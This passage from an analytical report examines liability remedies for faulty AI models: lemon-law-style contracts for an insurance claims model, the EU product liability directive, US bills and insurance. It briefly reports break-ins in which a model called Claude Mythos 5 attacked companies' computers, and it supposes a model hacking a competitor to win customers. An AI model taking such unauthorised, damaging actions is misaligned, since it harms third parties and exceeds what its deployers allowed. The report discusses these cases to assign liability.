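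Progress since then has been uneven. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds that the existing systems for reporting AI flaws are fragmented, and presents its own. Companies may also dispute that a reported behaviour is a flaw, arguing, in the words of the title of a 2025 study of AI vendors' policies on such reports, that *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. This argument is sometimes good, since a security company may want a model that can write attack code, but a vendor could use it to reject almost any report.

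Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them for testing its product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may report a vulnerability to the authorities, who must keep the information confidential, and a voluntary report creates no new obligations for the person who makes it. But these provisions do not permit testing that a company's terms of use forbid, so they give researchers less legal protection than Longpre and colleagues wanted.

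Outside reports could prove that a seller knew of a defect, which the Commission had found no way to do. CALPIRG's volunteers could show that car dealers withheld information because the volunteers had given them a written report. A coordination centre that kept a dated copy of every report would provide the same kind of evidence about AI developers. If a developer received a report on March 3 with the exact request that fails, it could not easily deny in June that it knew of the fault.

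Outsiders are most likely to look for faults that make news or earn a reward. Few will check how a model values water damage in insurance claims in Portuguese, and outsiders don't have the insurer's claims to test it on. Reports of such faults will have to come mainly from deployers.

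## Remedies that apply whatever the seller knew

An insurer that reports a fault in its model may get neither a repair nor a refund, because today's contracts seldom require the developer to provide either. A lemon law gives the owner of a new car a right to both, and she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer knew about the defect. Developers and deployers could write similar rights into their contracts, or a legislature could require them.

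### A lemon law for a claims model

Suppose an insurer pays $120,000 a year, in advance, for a model that decides 250,000 claims, and the developer promises that no more than 2 percent of the decisions will be wrong. Each step of the Massachusetts lemon law for new cars then has a counterpart.

| Step | New car in Massachusetts | Claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The manufacturer's warranty | At most 2 percent of decisions wrong |
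| Qualifying failure | A defect that substantially affects use, market value or safety | 18 or more wrong decisions in a random sample of 500 |
| Chances to repair | Three attempts or 15 business days in the workshop, then a final attempt | Two updates, each within 30 days |
| Check on the repair | The defect does not come back | A new sample of 500, and a rerun of old claims that the model had decided correctly |
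| Exit | Refund or replacement, less an allowance for use | Refund of part of the fee, and 90 days to move to another model |

The deadline for each update matters more than the number of updates, because the model decides about 20,000 more claims for every month the developer takes.

Most deployers are businesses, and car lemon laws mostly exclude businesses. A legislature could make these terms compulsory for small deployers and the default for large companies, which could bargain for different ones.

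The law could require the developer to state an error rate and then hold the developer to it, instead of setting a rate such as 2 percent itself. A developer might promise no better than 20 percent, but a buyer can see that this is worse than 2 percent, so she learns more from it than from the words "as is".

### Eighteen errors in 500

Nobody will check all 250,000 decisions, so the two sides need a sample and a rule for reading it. Suppose the model gets exactly 2 percent of claims wrong, the most the contract allows. The chance of finding at least *k* errors in *n* randomly chosen decisions is

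Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* decisions are wrong. For 18 or more errors in 500, the chance is 1.34 percent. For four or more in 100, it is 14.10 percent.

Eighteen errors in 500 claims are good evidence of a breach, but four in 100 are not, even though the error rate is higher (4 percent against 3.6). A model that meets the promised error rate makes two errors per 100 claims on average and could easily make four by chance. In 500 claims it makes ten on average and would rarely make 18.

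Four errors in 100 don't show that the model performs as promised either, because a bad model can easily make few errors in a small sample. The table compares two triggers that are about equally unlikely to flag a model that performs as promised.

| Trigger | Chance of reaching it if 2% of decisions are wrong | Chance of reaching it if 4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 18 errors in 500 | 1.3% | 71% |
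| 6 errors in 100 | 1.5% | 21% |

If the insurer checked only 100 decisions, it would have about a four-in-five chance of missing a model that makes errors at twice the promised rate. When it finds four errors in 100, it should draw a larger sample.

A model that meets the promised error rate will sometimes set off the trigger by chance. If 1,000 customers each test a model that is wrong exactly 2 percent of the time, about 13 of them will find 18 errors or more. The second sample, taken after the repair, protects the developer, because such a model has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of failing both tests. A developer can also reduce this risk by promising an error rate of 2 percent for a model that is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

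### Who draws the sample and who marks it

Software can draw the decisions at random from the full log, provided neither the insurer nor the developer can edit the log and both can see how the draw worked. Otherwise the insurer may pick the decisions that customers complained about, or the developer may prefer short, typed claims.

The number of tests also needs a limit. An insurer that tests every month has about a 15 percent chance over a year of catching a model that is wrong exactly 2 percent of the time, so an insurer that wanted to escape its contract could keep testing until the model failed.

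Someone then has to decide which of the 500 decisions were wrong. The insurer's staff know its rules best, but they have an interest in finding errors, and even honest mistakes can greatly change the result. Suppose they catch every real error but also mark 1 in 100 correct decisions as wrong. A model with a true error rate of 2 percent then appears to have one of almost 3 percent, and its chance of reaching 18 errors rises from 1.3 percent to 24 percent. To prevent this, two people could mark each decision without seeing each other's marks, and an outsider whom both sides accept could settle their disagreements.

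If each decision takes ten minutes to check, one person needs about 83 hours for the sample. At $60 an hour, having two people each check the full sample costs about $10,000. That is tolerable on a $120,000 contract but far too much on one worth $2,000 a year. Because small deployers all use the same model, they could share the work through a trade body if their claims are similar.

### When the deployer changes the prompt or the data

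Halfway through the year, the insurer rewrites the instructions it gives the model, and errors rise. The developer blames the new instructions. If the contract includes a copy of the original instructions, the developer can use them to rerun the sampled claims on the same version of the model. If the errors fall from 18 to 9, the insurer's changes probably caused the increase.

An insurer that deploys an AI system has to be able to correct a telephone number in its instructions without losing the developer's promise, though the developer might want any change to cancel it. A carmaker that accuses an owner of abusing her car has to prove it, and a developer that blames a defect on the deployer's changes could carry the same burden. The developer should be able to test this at little expense by running the system with the instructions from before and after the change.

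Changes in the claims themselves are harder to notice. Suppose the model gets 1 percent of typed claims wrong and 6 percent of handwritten ones. If a fifth of the claims are handwritten, the overall error rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 percent,

and the developer has kept its promise. Then the insurer starts accepting photographs of paper forms, and the handwritten share doubles to two fifths. The error rate rises to 3 percent although the model is as good as it was. Separate promises for typed and handwritten claims would avoid the dispute. They would also show the insurer in advance what the photographs were going to cost it.

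### Repairs that break something else

Unlike a repair to one car, an update that fixes an AI model for one customer can make it worse for another. For example, a change that makes the model better at reading handwritten dates may make it worse at Portuguese.

Before the repair, the insurer could set aside 2,000 old claims that the model decided correctly, and afterwards have the updated model decide them again. Suppose it gets 40 wrong, 32 of them in Portuguese. Some of these errors may be due to chance, so the developer also reruns the old version, which gets ten wrong. The insurer receives few claims in Portuguese, so the new version could pass the random sample of 500 and still be useless for customers who file in Portuguese.

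The contract has to allow for some new errors, because almost any update changes a few answers. It might treat a repair as failed if the new version gets more than 20 of the 2,000 wrong. Developers can also keep the old version available, so that a customer who is worse off after an update can go back to it.

If the second update fails too, the insurer gets a refund. Suppose it reported the errors after three months and the last repair failed after five. Under a rule like Massachusetts's, it pays for all five months of use and gets $70,000 back. California's rule counts use only up to the first request for repair, so the insurer would get $90,000 back. The California rule suits AI better because the developer earns nothing by delaying repairs. The insurer may still need the faulty model for a few weeks while it connects another one to its software, which is the reason for the 90 days.

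### Strict liability in the European Union

Contract remedies don't help a hospital patient who has no contract with the developer of an AI tool used in her care. Suppose the tool mistakes her weight in pounds for kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people harmed by a defective product a claim against its maker, whether or not the maker was careless. It expressly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026.

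The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain its articles, apply the rule to software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. They also treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If the tool's maker built it on another company's model and the fault is in the model, the patient can generally claim against both companies.

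The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so the maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable fault in a system card. Under the American Law Institute's warranty for software, by contrast, disclosing a defect is enough to avoid liability for it.

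The patient cannot see the developer's test records, but a court must order the developer to produce relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. She may ask only for what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the developer does not produce the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

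A further presumption applies when the technology makes proof too difficult. The patient then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The European Union's recitals give machine learning as an example and add that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, for instance by using the tool's log to show that the tool recommended the right dose and a nurse mistyped it.

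Several other rules suit products that change after sale. A developer that can still update its software cannot argue in its defence that a later update introduced the defect, or that the defect is only the lack of a safety update. A customer who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, takes on a manufacturer's liability. The developer cannot use an "as is" clause against the injured person. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the developer has no reason to delay a repair for fear that it will look like an admission.

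The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a program online is not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the program into a paid product is. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a large company that gives away a model, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity, and the company may publish the model partly to attract customers to its paid services. A court would have to look at the company's business, because calling the model "open" would not settle the question.

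Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The insurer that approved $900,000 of bad claims therefore gets nothing. Neither does an applicant whom a model wrongly refused a loan, because pure financial loss and discrimination are not covered. A health insurer that paid for the patient's treatment may be able to take over her claim, but the claim is still for her injury.

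### Defects that nobody could have discovered

One part of the directive still depends on what was knowable. A maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while the maker still controlled it. What the developer itself knew is irrelevant, as is whether it looked for the defect. The defence would probably apply to the four states a defect can be in before release as follows.

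| State of the defect | Can the developer use the defence? |
|---|---|
| Found | No |
| Findable at reasonable cost | No |
| Findable only in use | Probably not, once reports from users could have revealed it to a developer that still runs the model |
| Not findable with any available test | Perhaps |

The wording does not mention the cost of finding a fault. A fault that occurs once in ten million requests might take 30 million tests to find, but a court could still reasonably hold that it was discoverable.

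The break-ins by Claude Mythos 5 show how hard the last row could be to apply. They mostly harmed companies, which the directive does not protect, but the defence would have mattered if a person had been injured. Anthropic's audits had missed the danger, but soon afterwards the company built an exercise that revealed it. The exercise apparently required a new idea but no new science, so the defence should probably fail. A developer would answer that the idea for a test is itself part of technical knowledge.

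The answer may also depend on the country. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. A state may keep an existing rule that makes companies liable even for undiscoverable defects. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg had such a rule for all products. A state may also introduce a new rule of this kind for particular types of product, if the public interest justifies it and the rule is proportionate. A developer selling one model across Europe could have the defence in some countries but not in others.

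### Unintended actions in the American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, expect existing liability law to work better than new rules. But the article finds few precedents on who pays for harm an AI agent causes or how careful its maker has to be. Developers and deployers both shape a model's behaviour, so each can blame the other.

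The SAFE AI Act would place more of this risk on developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft makes a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties. That would fit the break-ins better than the European rule does. The third parties whose computers Mythos 5 attacked could cite the attack itself, and the developer's insistence that it was unintended would support their claim.

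"Unintended" could still be hard to apply. If a deployer tells a model to win a customer back by any means and the model hacks a competitor, the developer did not intend the attack, but the deployer may have partly invited it. The final text would need to specify whose intention counts and whether the developer can recover some of the cost from the deployer.

The bill is only a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors, and most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law. One of the sponsors, Don Beyer, was still asking experts for comments on the coming text in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger protections.

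Other members of Congress have proposed narrower rules. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). They reason that companies that may have to pay will try harder to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Civil liability can have that effect without proof of knowledge. Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused knew or intended, so prosecutors could face the same difficulty the Federal Trade Commission had with car dealers.

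### Warranties and insurance

A developer that promises refunds may not have the money when customers claim them. An insurer can take on that risk for a fee. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering legal claims against companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected.

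Ordinary business insurance may not cover harm from generative AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for many American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude such harm from general liability cover. A deployer whose policy includes such a clause needs separate cover or a better promise from the developer.

Buyers can also learn how risky a model is from the price of cover. Suppose an underwriter will pay a deployer $60,000 if a model fails its tests and two repair attempts don't fix it. If the underwriter thinks this has a 5 percent chance of happening, it expects to pay $3,000 and might charge $4,500. For a model it considers four times as risky, it expects to pay $12,000 and has to charge more than that. A small firm that can't interpret a system card can compare the two prices. The underwriter has a reason to set them accurately, because it loses money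 if it charges too little. With little claims history to go on, it will probably ask the developer for test results and charge more when they are missing.

### Why a developer would look for faults

The case for all these remedies is that they reward a developer for preventing failures, and nobody has to prove what it knew. A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, as it did for the developer discussed earlier, which saw an 80 percent chance of a flaw in its model and preferred not to test.

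Now suppose it has to compensate deployers in full, paying 60 for a flaw nobody knew about and 40 for one it had warned them of. Deployers pay 100 for the model either way. If the developer tests, for 5, and reports what it finds, it can expect

100 − 0.8 × 40 − 5 = 63,

and if it does not test,

100 − 0.8 × 60 = 52.

The seller now prefers to test. Even a test that found half of all flaws would cost it 5 and save it 8 on average. A refund gives a weaker incentive than full compensation, because the fee may be much smaller than the harm. In the laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues ran, liability also worked better than improved information.

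### Careless deployers

An insurer that can get its money back may stop checking the model's decisions. A refund limits this problem because the insurer still bears the cost of every claim it wrongly pays. The contract can also set conditions, such as requiring a person to review every claim above $100,000.

Developers can abuse such conditions. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies sometimes place a person in an AI system's decisions mainly to absorb the blame, even though that person cannot understand the system well enough to catch its mistakes. A claims handler who has to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If the contract excuses the developer whenever a reviewer approved the error, the promise is nearly worthless. The contract should excuse the developer only when a reviewer with a reasonable workload would have noticed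 the error.

Under the European directive, a victim's own carelessness can reduce what the developer owes her, but a deployer's carelessness cannot. If the dosing tool was defective and the hospital was careless, the patient can recover full compensation from the developer, which may then pursue the hospital under national law.

### One flaw, a thousand refunds

A supplier that guarantees 1,000 separately built machines for $60,000 each, when each has a 5 percent chance of failing, expects to pay for about 50 failures, or $3 million. It will rarely pay more than $4 million. A developer that gives 1,000 customers the same guarantee on one model also expects to pay $3 million. But if the only danger is a single flaw that affects every customer, it has a 95 percent chance of paying nothing and a 5 percent chance of paying $60 million. A payout that large could bankrupt a small developer, and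 an underwriter covering several customers of the same model has the same problem.

Identical copies also make prevention cheaper. A $500,000 test that halves the chance of the flaw would save $1.5 million in expected refunds. The right to repair also helps, because one good update can satisfy every customer before any refund is due. A developer can also release a model to 50 customers first to see whether it performs as promised. For the risk that remains, the law could require the developer to hold insurance or a reserve, because a refund claim against a bankrupt company is worth little.

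### Losses that a refund does not cover

The $90,000 refund does not cover $900,000 of wrongly approved claims. The contract could add a fixed payment for each error beyond the promised 2 percent. If the true error rate was 3.6 percent, the model made about 1,700 extra errors in five months, and at $50 each the developer would owe roughly $83,000. But 18 errors in a sample of 500 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from just over 2 percent to between 5 and 6 percent, so this payment needs a larger sample than a refund does.

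A fixed payment also works much better for small, frequent errors than for a single mistake that costs $1 million. The insurer can avoid using the model for large claims, or buy cover for them.

People outside the contract have less choice. Herbosch contrasts a driver who decides to use a self-driving car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without her knowledge. The driver can compare promises and prices beforehand, but the patient can only claim compensation afterwards, which strict liability allows if she is injured. A loan applicant rejected by a biased model has no claim under the European directive. She would have to rely on discrimination law, and may find it hard to show how the model reached its decision.

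### Good models that nobody sells

The most serious drawback of these remedies would go unnoticed, because nobody counts the useful models that developers decide not to release. Suppose a free medical chatbot does 100 units of good, mostly by catching illnesses early, and 40 units of harm through bad advice. The developer earns 30 units from it. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses 10 and withdraws the chatbot, and society loses a net benefit of 60. Herbosch lists benefits to people other than the developer among the few features of AI that may call for changes to ordinary liability law.

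Exempting such products altogether would leave injured people to bear their losses while everyone else benefits. A government that wanted to keep the chatbot available could subsidise it or compensate the injured from public funds. Developers of paid products can usually raise their prices to cover the cost, as carmakers do for warranties.

The danger is smaller under a lemon law, because the developer chooses what to promise. A developer that is unsure of a new model can promise an error rate of at most 10 percent, sell the model cheaply as experimental, and promise a lower rate when it has better evidence. Massachusetts similarly ties a used car's compulsory warranty to its mileage.
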